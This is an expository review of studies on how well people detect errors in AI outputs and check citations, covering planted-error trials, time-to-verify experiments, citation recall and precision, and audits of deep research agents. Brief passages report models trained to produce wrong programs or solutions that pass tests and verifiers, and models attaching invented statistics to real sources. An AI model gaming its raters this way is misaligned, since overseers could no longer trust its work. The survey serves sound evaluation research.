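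A larger trial at the same journal tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Averages like these hide differences between reviewers. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the first paper. If all reviewers were equally good and caught each error independently, the standard deviation could be at most

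√(9 × 0.287 × 0.713) ≈ 1.36,

where 0.287 is 2.58 divided by 9. The actual spread is larger, so a reviewer who caught one error was more likely to catch others. Some reviewers were probably more skilled, and some probably kept looking for longer.

Detection rates also differed between errors, which matters more for local verifiability. In all three papers, reviewers were best at catching biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Reviewers did particularly badly on errors about the context of the study. Planting several errors in the same document lets an experimenter measure how often the same raters catch each one, and so rank the parts by how easy they are to check.

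However, these trials count the errors that reviewers reported, which may be fewer than the errors they noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of Godlee's reviewers recalled listing three fatal flaws, saying there were more, and offering to take a closer look if the editors wanted a fuller list. That reviewer scored at most three out of eight, regardless of how many other errors they had noticed. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, likewise suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough errors to condemn the paper. This undercount grows with the number of errors in a document. Researchers can avoid it by planting only one error in each copy or by asking reviewers for a verdict on every part.

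Knowing about the experiment can have the opposite effect. The reviewers in the training trial knew that the papers were part of a study. Some also discovered that the papers were altered versions of published articles, and either assumed they must be good or searched harder for errors.

Reviewers in the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper, while those in the untrained group found 2.13. Six months after the training, there was no longer clear evidence of a benefit. Cochrane reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

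Catch rates also depend on what surrounds the error. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers each judged one of two versions of a paper. The versions were identical except that one reported a positive main finding and the other reported no difference between treatments. Reviewers detected more errors in the version that reported no difference. An error may therefore be harder to catch in a convincing answer than in a disappointing one, so experimenters comparing catch rates for two parts of an output should keep the rest of it the same.

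### Errors that models plant

Paying people to write bugs is expensive, and models can do it cheaply. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 insert errors into papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each error had to invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out trivial edits. This produced 713 papers with one planted error each. Gemini wrote 448 of the errors and GPT 5 wrote 265.

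Five models then each ranked the passages most likely to contain a major error. GPT 5 did best. The planted error was among its top three passages 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 15.7% and 19.8%. The models are about a year old, and the results measure how hard the errors are for models to find, not for people.

Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers partly because mistakes already in a paper can distort the score. A model may report a serious original error instead of the planted one and get no credit. The same could happen with ChatGPT's code, since an answer may have contained bugs before the contractor edited it.

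*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also has a model corrupt answers, for example by swapping one name or place for another or by leaving out something crucial. The same model rates how hard each error would be for a general reader to spot (low, medium or high). These ratings take almost no effort to produce, but they are predictions about readers, so one would have to check them against real detection rates before using them as a proxy for local verifiability.

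| Experiment | Where the errors were | Who looked for them | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | Misleading summaries | People | 27% alone, 45% with critiques |
| McAleese and colleagues | ChatGPT's code | Contractors | About 25% |
| Godlee's trial, in Smith | One medical paper | Journal reviewers | 25% (median) |
| Schroter and colleagues | Three medical papers | Journal reviewers | 29%, 30% and 33% |
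| Xi and colleagues | Machine-learning papers | GPT 5 | 19% with three guesses, 39% with ten |

Unaided people found between a quarter and a third of the errors in all four experiments that tested them. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because whoever plants the errors decides how subtle they are. It is more informative to compare results within an experiment, between kinds of error, between raters, or between working with and without help.

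### How planted errors differ from a model's own

A planted error may clash with the text around it. In the Harwick answer from the first section, suppose an experimenter changes only the reservoir's volume, from 4.2 to 4.6 million cubic metres. At 35,000 cubic metres a day, 4.6 million would last 131 days, but the answer still gives 120. A rater can notice this by dividing, without opening the annual report. A model that had the wrong volume would probably have written 131, and a rater could catch that error only by looking up the source. The experimenter has to carry the change through the whole answer, or the test will make the cited fact look easier to check than it is.

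McAleese and colleagues tested for giveaways of this kind by training models to tell edited code from unedited code. This was difficult for small models, and larger ones did better. So the edits had no obvious giveaway, although they could have had subtler ones that an experienced programmer might notice.

There is also direct evidence that the inserted bugs differed in kind from natural ones. CriticGPT was trained mostly on inserted bugs, and the version without an added search step did better, relative to ChatGPT, on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues explain that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. They list the difference between inserted and natural errors as a key limitation of their study. They also note that real bugs can be spread over many lines, whereas one can usually point to a contractor's bug.

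For studying what RLHF does to errors, the most serious difference between planted and natural bugs is how they are selected. The training that Wen and colleagues studied favoured wrong programs that pass simple tests. A contractor's bug goes through no comparable selection, except the check against a model critic. Detection rates for planted bugs could therefore overestimate how many errors reviewers catch when a model is trained on human approval. They could also underestimate it when a model makes careless mistakes, because the contractors were trying to be subtle. The detected bugs can't show which is the case because they exclude every natural error that nobody found, and estimating the number of those takes other methods.

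McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert errors that resemble a model's usual output. The sneaky prover of Kirchner and colleagues comes close, because its training rewarded wrong solutions that a verifier accepted. The models in FLAWS only followed instructions to insert errors, and the errors a model writes on request may differ from the ones it makes by accident.

The alternative to planting bugs is to use natural errors and establish the ground truth another way. Elicit's *Factored Verification* looked for statements in model-written summaries that the source didn't support. In a small sample, people missed over half of the true cases until they inspected a checking model's reasoning. This count leaves out errors that neither the people nor the model noticed, so the real miss rate may be higher.

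McAleese and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on programming-contest problems, where tests can show whether a program works. They sampled many programs from ChatGPT and paired ones that passed with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program from each pair, without running any code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early critic model made no significant difference. The bugs were ChatGPT's own, and the tests established which programs were faulty. But the tests don't locate the bugs, so a programmer would have to find the bug in each failing program before anyone could score the program's parts separately.

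## Timing how long a person needs to check a sentence

Time to verify is how long a rater takes to decide whether a part of the output is correct or whether its source supports it. These are separate questions, because a source can support a false claim. Experiments on citations usually time how long raters take to check whether the source supports the claim. Researchers can time raters on any sentence that a model writes, but to measure how many errors raters catch, they have to know where the errors are.

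### From quotation to free synthesis

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed people as they checked single sentences against the cited sources. They wanted to know whether sentences become harder to check as a model moves away from the wording of its sources. Write *u* for a sentence (or a longer passage, for the extractive kind) and *Q* for the quotes it cites. "*Q* ⇒ *u*" means that *u* follows from the quotes, and "*Q* ⇔ *u*" means that each follows from the other, so they contain the same information. The five kinds of output are:

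| Kind | Definition | What the model may do |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is a single quote | List passages, as a search engine does |
| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quote word for word, in quotation marks | Join quotes with a few words of its own |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* | Reword, without adding or dropping information |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* | Also drop information and draw conclusions |
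| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u* | Also add claims without a citation |

One question was whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The quoted answer gives four quotes about the films and their directors but doesn't answer the question. The entailed answer is "No", followed by the two directors' nationalities, in one sentence with three citations. A rater has to combine several sources to confirm that sentence. Someone reading the quoted answer also has to combine them to work out that the answer is no, but time to verify doesn't include that work.

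GPT-4 wrote the quoted answers from passages it was given, then rewrote them as paraphrased, entailed and abstractive answers, so all four kinds draw on the same quotes. Worledge and colleagues also tested two systems that can add citations after writing. In one, called GPT-4 + Vertex, GPT-4 answered without sources, then Google's Vertex software looked for passages to cite. The other was Google Gemini, tested as of August and September 2024. Both are far behind current systems.

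The 480 questions included ordinary web searches, requests for explanations that a third-grader could follow, questions requiring several steps of reasoning, and medical questions. Thirty-one raters from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw each sentence next to its sources, with the cited quotes highlighted. They decided whether the sources together supported everything in the sentence, and the timer stopped when they submitted their answer. No rater checked citations in two kinds of output for the same question, because already knowing the sources would have made the second check faster.

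### Relative time to verify

People read at different speeds and often get faster with practice. Worledge and colleagues therefore divided each time by the same rater's average time for quoted sentences:

relative time to verify for kind *g* = average of *t*<sub>*a*,*s*</sub> / *q*<sub>*a*</sub>,

where *t*<sub>*a*,*s*</sub> is the time that rater *a* spent on sentence *s*, *q*<sub>*a*</sub> is that rater's average for quoted sentences, and the average covers all checks of sentences of kind *g*. If one rater takes 20 seconds for quoted sentences and 30 for paraphrased ones, and another takes 60 and 90, both have a relative time of 1.5. This correction was especially important for GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini. Raters checked those answers a month after the others, and only 14 of the original raters were still taking part. They also checked quoted sentences again in the same sessions, which gave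 a new baseline.

Paraphrasing a quoted answer increased the time per sentence by over 40%. Sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex took about three times as long as quoted ones. Support for the sentences fell at the same time:

| Output | Sentences fully supported | Citations per cited sentence | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 1.19 | 57 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 1.33 | 60 |
| Entailed | 85% | 1.90 | 33 |
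| Abstractive | 76% | 1.75 | 38 |
| GPT-4 + Vertex | 43% | 3.14 | 34 |
| Gemini | 17% | 1.00 | 48 |

The first column covers all sentences. For only those sentences that need a citation, Gemini's figure is 15.0%. The share of properly cited sentences for GPT-4 + Vertex was just under half the share for extractive output. Most of the unsupported sentences from GPT-4 + Vertex and Gemini had no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In entailed answers, two thirds of the unsupported sentences had citations that supported only some of their claims, so a rater had to read the sources to notice the problem.

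The threefold increase for GPT-4 + Vertex probably has a lot to do with the number of citations. Its cited sentences had 2.6 times as many citations as quoted sentences, so the time per citation rose only slightly. But the number of citations can't explain everything, because Gemini never gave more than one per sentence and its sentences still took longer to check than any of the four kinds that GPT-4 wrote from quotes.

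The time needed to check a quote also depends on whether the reader trusts that it is exact. The instructions stated that every quotation matched its source word for word, so raters only had to check that it wasn't out of context. A reader without this guarantee would also have to compare the wording. Even an exact quote can mislead when it is taken out of context. For example, one answer about the Indian constitution quoted the statement "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page, where it was one of several statements in an exam question that asked which were correct.

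### Does missing support explain the delay?

A rater can stop reading after finding support for a sentence, but has to read every cited passage to conclude that there is none. Suppose a sentence cites *m* passages, each of which takes *s* seconds to read. If one passage, in a random position, contains the support, finding it takes (*m* + 1)*s*/2 seconds on average. If none does, establishing that takes *ms* seconds. With three passages, the times are 2*s* and 3*s*. The freer kinds of output had more unsupported sentences, so this effect alone could have made them slower to check.

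Worledge and colleagues repeated the comparison with only those sentences whose citations fully supported them. Raters did take longer over unsupported sentences, but relative time still rose from quotation to free synthesis among the supported ones, so missing support doesn't explain the main result.

The differences in checking time are smaller for whole answers. Entailed and abstractive answers have far fewer words than quoted ones, and checking one took about as long as checking a quoted answer, or somewhat longer. These figures are noisier and cover only answers with a citation in every sentence, but they suggest that a developer who wants to save readers time should consider answer length as well as time per sentence.

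A more serious limitation is that nobody independently established which sentences were fully supported. The percentages in the table come from the same raters who were being timed, so the experiment can't show whether the quicker verdicts were as accurate as the slower ones. Worledge and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether citations help people notice a model's false statements.

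### Changing the output to save time

Several groups have tried to make checking faster by changing what the model writes. In *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write basketball reports from a table of match statistics. Where a report needs a number such as 30, the model writes the name of the table cell that contains it. Software then fills in the number and keeps the link, so a reader who points at "30" sees which cell it came from.

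Sixty people each checked four reports, two with links and two without. The researchers planted an error in each report with 50% probability, by swapping a number for another from the table that differed by at most 2. Links cut the average checking time by about 20%, from 2.50 minutes to 1.98. People also found the linked reports easier to check, and they found errors equally often in both conditions. However, with only about 60 faulty reports per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in the detection rate. The links also don't cover the words around the numbers. A report could take a player's 30 points from the right cell and then wrongly call them a career best.

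Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, shortened the text that raters have to read. Their model first copies relevant snippets from the sources, then plans which snippets belong in which sentence, and writes the sentences from this plan. The snippets then serve as citations. They compared this with a method that cites whole documents:

| Task | Cited text per sentence, in tokens | Average checking time | Sentences supported by their citations |
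|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 844 → 75 | 47 → 22 seconds | 89.3% → 79.9% |
| Answers to questions | 2,153 → 48 | 59 → 35 seconds | 87.6% → 94.4% |

The cited text became 11 times shorter for summaries and 45 times shorter for answers, but checking times only fell by about half. Raters had probably skimmed the long documents, so the length of the cited text is a poor guide to checking time. For summaries, the shorter citations also gave less support. About 42% of the unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the snippet in the source. A rater can quickly decide that a snippet doesn't support a sentence, but a reader who wants to know whether the sentence is true still has to open the document, and the 22 seconds of checking time don't include that step.

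*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025), a later system from some of the same researchers, lets readers highlight a phrase and see only the source text for that phrase. Its developers measured how much this shortens the source text but did not time any readers. In a small manual check of summaries, whole documents supported 91.5% of the facts, while the snippets the system picked supported only 39.0%. A reader would get through the snippets quickly but often wouldn't find support for the fact being checked.

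*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) tested a system that shows readers pieces of evidence one at a time, in order of usefulness, until they can decide. Readers needed an average of 2.48 sentences and succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 3.85 sentences and 74% when they got a selected set of evidence. The experiment measured effort in sentences rather than seconds.

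### When faster checking means more mistakes

A text can also save readers time by persuading them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, without a time limit. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third instead saw ChatGPT's explanation, based on those paragraphs, of why the claim was true or false. A fourth group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. A fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

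People who read the explanation took 1.01 minutes per claim and were right 74% of the time. Those who read the paragraphs took 2.53 minutes and were right 73% of the time. Without any evidence, people were right 59% of the time. On these averages, explanations look clearly better than paragraphs. The picture changes when the claims are divided by whether ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict, which it did for 78% of them:

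| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| An explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, people were less accurate than random guessing. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so the time they took could not be used to tell the two apart. Showing people the paragraphs along with the explanation raised the time to 2.7 minutes, without a significant gain in accuracy over showing either alone. Giving people explanations for both sides made them less likely to accept ChatGPT's errors, but also less accurate when it was right.

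Whether explanations give readers higher average accuracy than paragraphs depends on how often the explanations are right. If *c* is the share of right explanations, the table implies an accuracy of 0.35 + 0.52*c* with explanations and 0.54 + 0.25*c* with paragraphs, which are equal when *c* is about 0.70. The ChatGPT of 2023 was above that level, and current models would probably be further above it. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, a better model would increase the average advantage of explanations, but readers would still misjudge 65% of the claims that the model got wrong.

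Across the whole experiment, the time people spent on a claim correlated only weakly with their accuracy (0.10). Among people who saw a single explanation, the correlation was −0.54, so longer times went with lower accuracy.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people checked details that a model had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the details were planted errors. People worked faster, and about as accurately, when they were given three paragraphs found by keyword search instead of the full article. The model's explanations also made people faster, but people who used them caught fewer errors. The researchers had told the model to justify every detail, including the wrong ones, so this result applies to explanations that defend an answer. Explanations from a model that was free to disagree might mislead people less.

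*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) used colours to link facts in a model's answer to the same facts in the question. Checking took 47 seconds on average with the highlights and 62 without, but the highlights also made wrong answers more convincing. With highlights, people recognised 84% of right answers as right but only 55% of wrong answers as wrong.

### Time limits and early stopping

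A time limit hides how long the slowest checks would have taken. Suppose that five raters need 1, 2, 2.5, 6 and 9 minutes to check a part. Their average is 4.1 minutes, but with a three-minute limit the recorded average is 2.3, and two of the verdicts are guesses. The median is 2.5 minutes with or without the limit, so it is the safer figure as long as more than half of the raters finish. When nearly everyone runs out of time, as in the QuALITY experiment by Wen and colleagues, the median isn't useful either, because it equals the limit. Experimenters should therefore also report how many raters reached the limit.

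Without a time limit, people decide when to stop. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten paragraphs averaged 188 words, or 1,880 in total. Reading them all in 2.53 minutes would require about 740 words a minute, roughly three times a normal reading speed. People must have skimmed, or stopped when they found something that seemed to settle the question. Stopping early is sensible if the evidence they found is conclusive, but the recorded time shows when a rater felt sure, which may be well before they have checked properly.

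What people do before checking a response can also change how long they spend on it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had first answered a model's clarifying questions spent less time reviewing its response than people who had not, whether or not the response contained errors. They also completed the evaluation in 27% less time. They may have known better what to look for or trusted the response more because the model had asked questions, and timing alone can't distinguish these explanations.

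### A part that is quick to check and easy to misjudge

The Harwick answer from the first section shows how badly checking time can mislead. Suppose the answer also contains the true but uncited sentence "Evaporation will take about 8% of the water". An experimenter makes wrong versions of this sentence, of the cited volume and of the calculation, and shows each version to 100 raters without a time limit.

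Every rater opens the annual report to check the cited volume and does the division to check the calculation. For the evaporation sentence, 10% of raters look up weather records and work out the loss, which takes 240 seconds and always gives the right verdict. The other 90% think the figure sounds reasonable and accept it after 10 seconds, whichever version they see. The average time for this sentence is 0.1 × 240 + 0.9 × 10 = 33 seconds.

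| Part | Average time | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited volume | 70 seconds | 90% | 2% | 94% |
| Calculation | 40 seconds | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| Evaporation | 33 seconds | 10% | 0% | 55% |

The evaporation sentence has the shortest average checking time, but its balanced score makes it by far the hardest to check, with raters doing little better than chance. A real check takes six times as long as the calculation, but so few people attempt one that it barely affects the average.

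Researchers who report time to verify should therefore also report the balanced score, and give separate times for right and wrong versions. They could also give different groups of raters different amounts of time and measure how long raters need to reach a score of, for example, 80% on each part. This would still fail for the evaporation sentence, because most raters stop after 10 seconds however much time they have. Asking raters to point to the evidence for their verdict would help separate those who checked quickly from those who didn't check at all.

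## Whether a claim can be traced to the source it cites

Whether a source supports a sentence doesn't depend on when a reader decides to stop checking, unlike the time the reader spends on it. An evaluator can open each cited page and record whether it supports the sentence. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) did this in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* for four search engines that answered questions in prose with numbered citations. They collected the answers in February and March 2023, so the scores are out of date, but researchers still use the paper's two measures.

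### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall is the percentage of sentences needing a citation that are fully supported by the citations they have. Liu and colleagues wanted a citation for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. The main exceptions were a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

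Citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, has to allow for sentences that need several sources. Let *F* be the number of citations that fully support their sentence on their own. Let *P* be the number that support only part of it, counted only where the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. If the answer has *N* citations,

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*.

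Take a version of the Harwick answer with three sentences and three sources, A, B and C:

> The Harwick reservoir held 4.2 million cubic metres on 1 March and supplies 90,000 people (A, B). The town draws 35,000 cubic metres a day, a tenth less than last year (A, C). At that rate, the water will last 120 days.

Suppose A is the annual report, which gives the volume and this year's draw but not the population or last year's draw. B is a council page that gives the population, and C is a page about hosepipe rules.

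| Sentence | Do its citations fully support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and population | Yes, A and B together | 2 of 2 |
| Daily draw | No, neither page supports "a tenth less" | 0 of 2 |
| 120 days | No, it has no citation | None to count |

Citation recall is 1/3, or 33%, and citation precision is 2/4, or 50%. The annual report supports half of the sentence about the daily draw, but that citation doesn't count because the rest of the sentence has no support.

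An evaluator needs to measure both recall and precision. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. It could also get perfect precision by adding a correct citation to one sentence and leaving the rest uncited.

Other researchers use the same names for different rules. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training research agents, a language model judges precision and passes any citation that supports some key points of the sentence. By that rule, the annual report would count both times and the Harwick answer's precision would be 75%. Precision scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat partial support the same way.

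### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues asked each search engine 1,450 questions, ranging from ordinary Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four annotators read the answers and the cited pages, and also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
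| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

On average, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, and about a quarter of the citations failed to support their sentence. YouChat often gave no citations, which greatly lowered the average share of fully supported sentences. The other three engines averaged 65% on that measure.

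The engines with more precise citations seemed less useful (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues think this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased their sources. A source nearly always supports text copied from it, but that text may not answer the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Bing Chat's sentences were also the closest to the wording of their sources.

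This explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The four pairs of averages in the table give the same correlation, so it compares four products. With four points, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about one time in twenty. It also doesn't show that answers from the same search engine seem more useful when their citations are worse.

### Deep research agents

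Deep research agents search the web many times and combine what they find into a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, built an automatic pipeline to check such reports:

1. Software reads the report's formatting to find the citations, splits the text into sentences and pairs each sentence with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also applies to the uncited sentences before it.
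2. The software fetches the text of every cited page.
3. Each pair gets three yes-or-no scores. "Link Works" records whether the page opens. "Relevant Content" records whether it is on the same topic as the sentence, and "Fact Check" whether it supports the facts in the sentence. A language model decides the last two.

They tested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
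|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Citations from the stronger models almost always lead to a working page on the right topic, so it is easy to overlook the low scores in the last column, which shows the share of supported pairs. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

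The scoring rules may explain part of the fall. The pipeline judges each citation separately, so two pages that together support a sentence can both fail. In the Harwick answer, all four citations would probably fail, for a score of 0%, compared with 50% under Liu and colleagues' rule. An agent that reads more pages may combine more of them in each sentence and lose points even when the support is complete. The relevance judge also received only 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact-checking judge received the same shortened text, it would have missed any support further down.

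The sample may also be smaller than it appears. Onweller and colleagues list 130 questions, but every success rate they report is a multiple of one thirtieth. One of those rates, 83.3%, can't come from 130 questions, so each model probably answered about 30. The gap between how often a cited page is relevant and how often it supports the claim is too large to be due to chance, but the ranking of models with similar scores means little.

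### Which part of the agent made the mistake

Deep research agents usually consist of several smaller agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. A fact or its citation can get lost or distorted each time one agent passes text to the next. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find where this happens.

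They start with a sentence in the final report that lacks proper support and compare it with the material that the orchestrator had. The test distinguishes four errors:

- The material doesn't fully support the sentence (hallucination).
- The material supports the sentence, but only with the help of passages that had no citation (uncited input reliance).
- The material had citations, but the agent left them all out (uncited output).
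- The agent kept some citations but dropped others that the sentence needs (insufficient citations).

If the orchestrator made none of these errors, the method moves back to whichever agent wrote the supporting passage and repeats the test there. It continues until it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that are hallucinations |
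|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Citation recall alone would not show the differences in the last column. Most of the failures in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation errors, such as the orchestrator dropping the source for a fact. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Both kinds of failure lower recall equally, but an invented statistic is much more likely to be false than a fact that lost its source.

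The share of errors attributed to the orchestrator is probably too high, because the search starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first error. If the researcher and the orchestrator both mishandle a fact, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%. On 50 sentences that people also classified, the method chose the same category as they did 76% of the time.

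Two simple changes to AI-Q, based on the diagnosis, each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70% without lowering report quality. One tells the orchestrator not to use information without a citation, and the other gives it extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

### From a working link to a true claim

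Tracing a claim to its source involves checking whether the link works and whether the page is on topic, supports the claim, and is itself correct. A source can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for their own work and saw failures on several of these checks. Some links led to missing or outdated pages, and one researcher got references that did not exist. Other sources had promising titles but did not support the claim.

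Neither citation recall nor the three scores in *Cited but Not Verified* test whether the source is right. The nearest attempt is in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, where Ouyang and Narechania (2026) rated the quality of 1,517 references from nine AI systems, scoring each from 1 to 4 on five criteria, including authority and accuracy. References from the model Qwen had the second-highest average for authority (3.22) but the lowest for accuracy (2.27). However, every reference that was invented or would not open got the lowest accuracy score, so a low average may reflect broken links as well as false statements.

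Liu and colleagues make clear that they measured verifiability and not factuality. Suppose that the Harwick reservoir really held 4.2 million cubic metres. Whether the claim is true and whether the cited page supports it can then combine in four ways:

| Claim in the answer | Cited page | Does the citation count as support? | A reader who opens only this page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million (true) | Gives 4.2 million | Yes | Rightly accepts the claim |
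| 4.2 million (true) | Doesn't give the volume | No | Can't decide |
| 4.6 million (false) | Gives 4.2 million | No | Rightly rejects the claim |
| 4.6 million (false) | Misprints the volume as 4.6 million | Yes | Wrongly accepts the claim |

For false claims, the citation score is higher when local verifiability is lower. A reader can easily catch the false volume if the cited page contradicts it, but can't catch it from a page that has the same error, and the citation counts as good only in the second case. An evaluator measuring local verifiability should ask whether the cited page would lead a reader to the right verdict, and count a clear contradiction of a false claim as a success. This takes more work because it requires ground truth about the claim as well as the citation.

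A model can also answer correctly but give wrong citations, so a reader who checks them might reject the answer. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, asked models questions about videos and had them cite the moments that supported each statement. On one dataset, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of the questions correctly. In a small sample of its responses, human annotators gave its citations 24.8 out of 100 on a score that combines precision and recall.

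### Whether people open citations

A citation can help only the readers who look at it, and few do. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary above the search results, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The researchers retrieved the summaries in April and matched clicks only to the first three sources, so they may have missed some clicks. Many people also search for things they have no reason to check.

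People asked to judge an answer don't check much more. Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to use the nine AI systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students pointed at only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5.

The academics whom Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed were more careful, but they checked selectively. Several put off checking a claim until they wanted to use it in their own writing. One confirmed a single quotation and then accepted three others without checking them. Some searched a paper for the model's wording and found nothing because the model had rephrased the passage. They had to look up the author or journal outside the chatbot to judge whether a source was reputable.

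In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage checking among 26 professionals in film, journalism, games and similar fields, who edited scripts about climate change with an AI assistant. Each person used two versions of the assistant, both with numbered citation badges that opened the source. One version also underlined quotations in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely they matched the source, and clicking the underlined words opened the source at that passage.

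| Measure | Badges only | Badges and underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (out of 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Times a person pointed at a citation | 3.5 | 21.4 |
| Times a person opened a source | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| People who opened any source | 11 of 26 | 17 of 26 |

Trust and pointing rose significantly, but the number of times people opened a source did not (*p* = 0.256). With only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a real increase. The extra trust may have been justified. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 quotations with yellow or red underlines and confirmed that 79 were wrong, so the warnings were informative. They did not review the green ones, which made up 94% of quotations, so nobody knows how many errors people accepted because of the green underlines.

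### Trust without checking

Because both versions had badges, that experiment can't show whether badges alone raise trust. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 303 people, who asked a chatbot their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant citations, and others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions.

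People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, and checking meant hovering over a citation to see its web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than those they didn't check, so the extra trust can't have come from finding good evidence.

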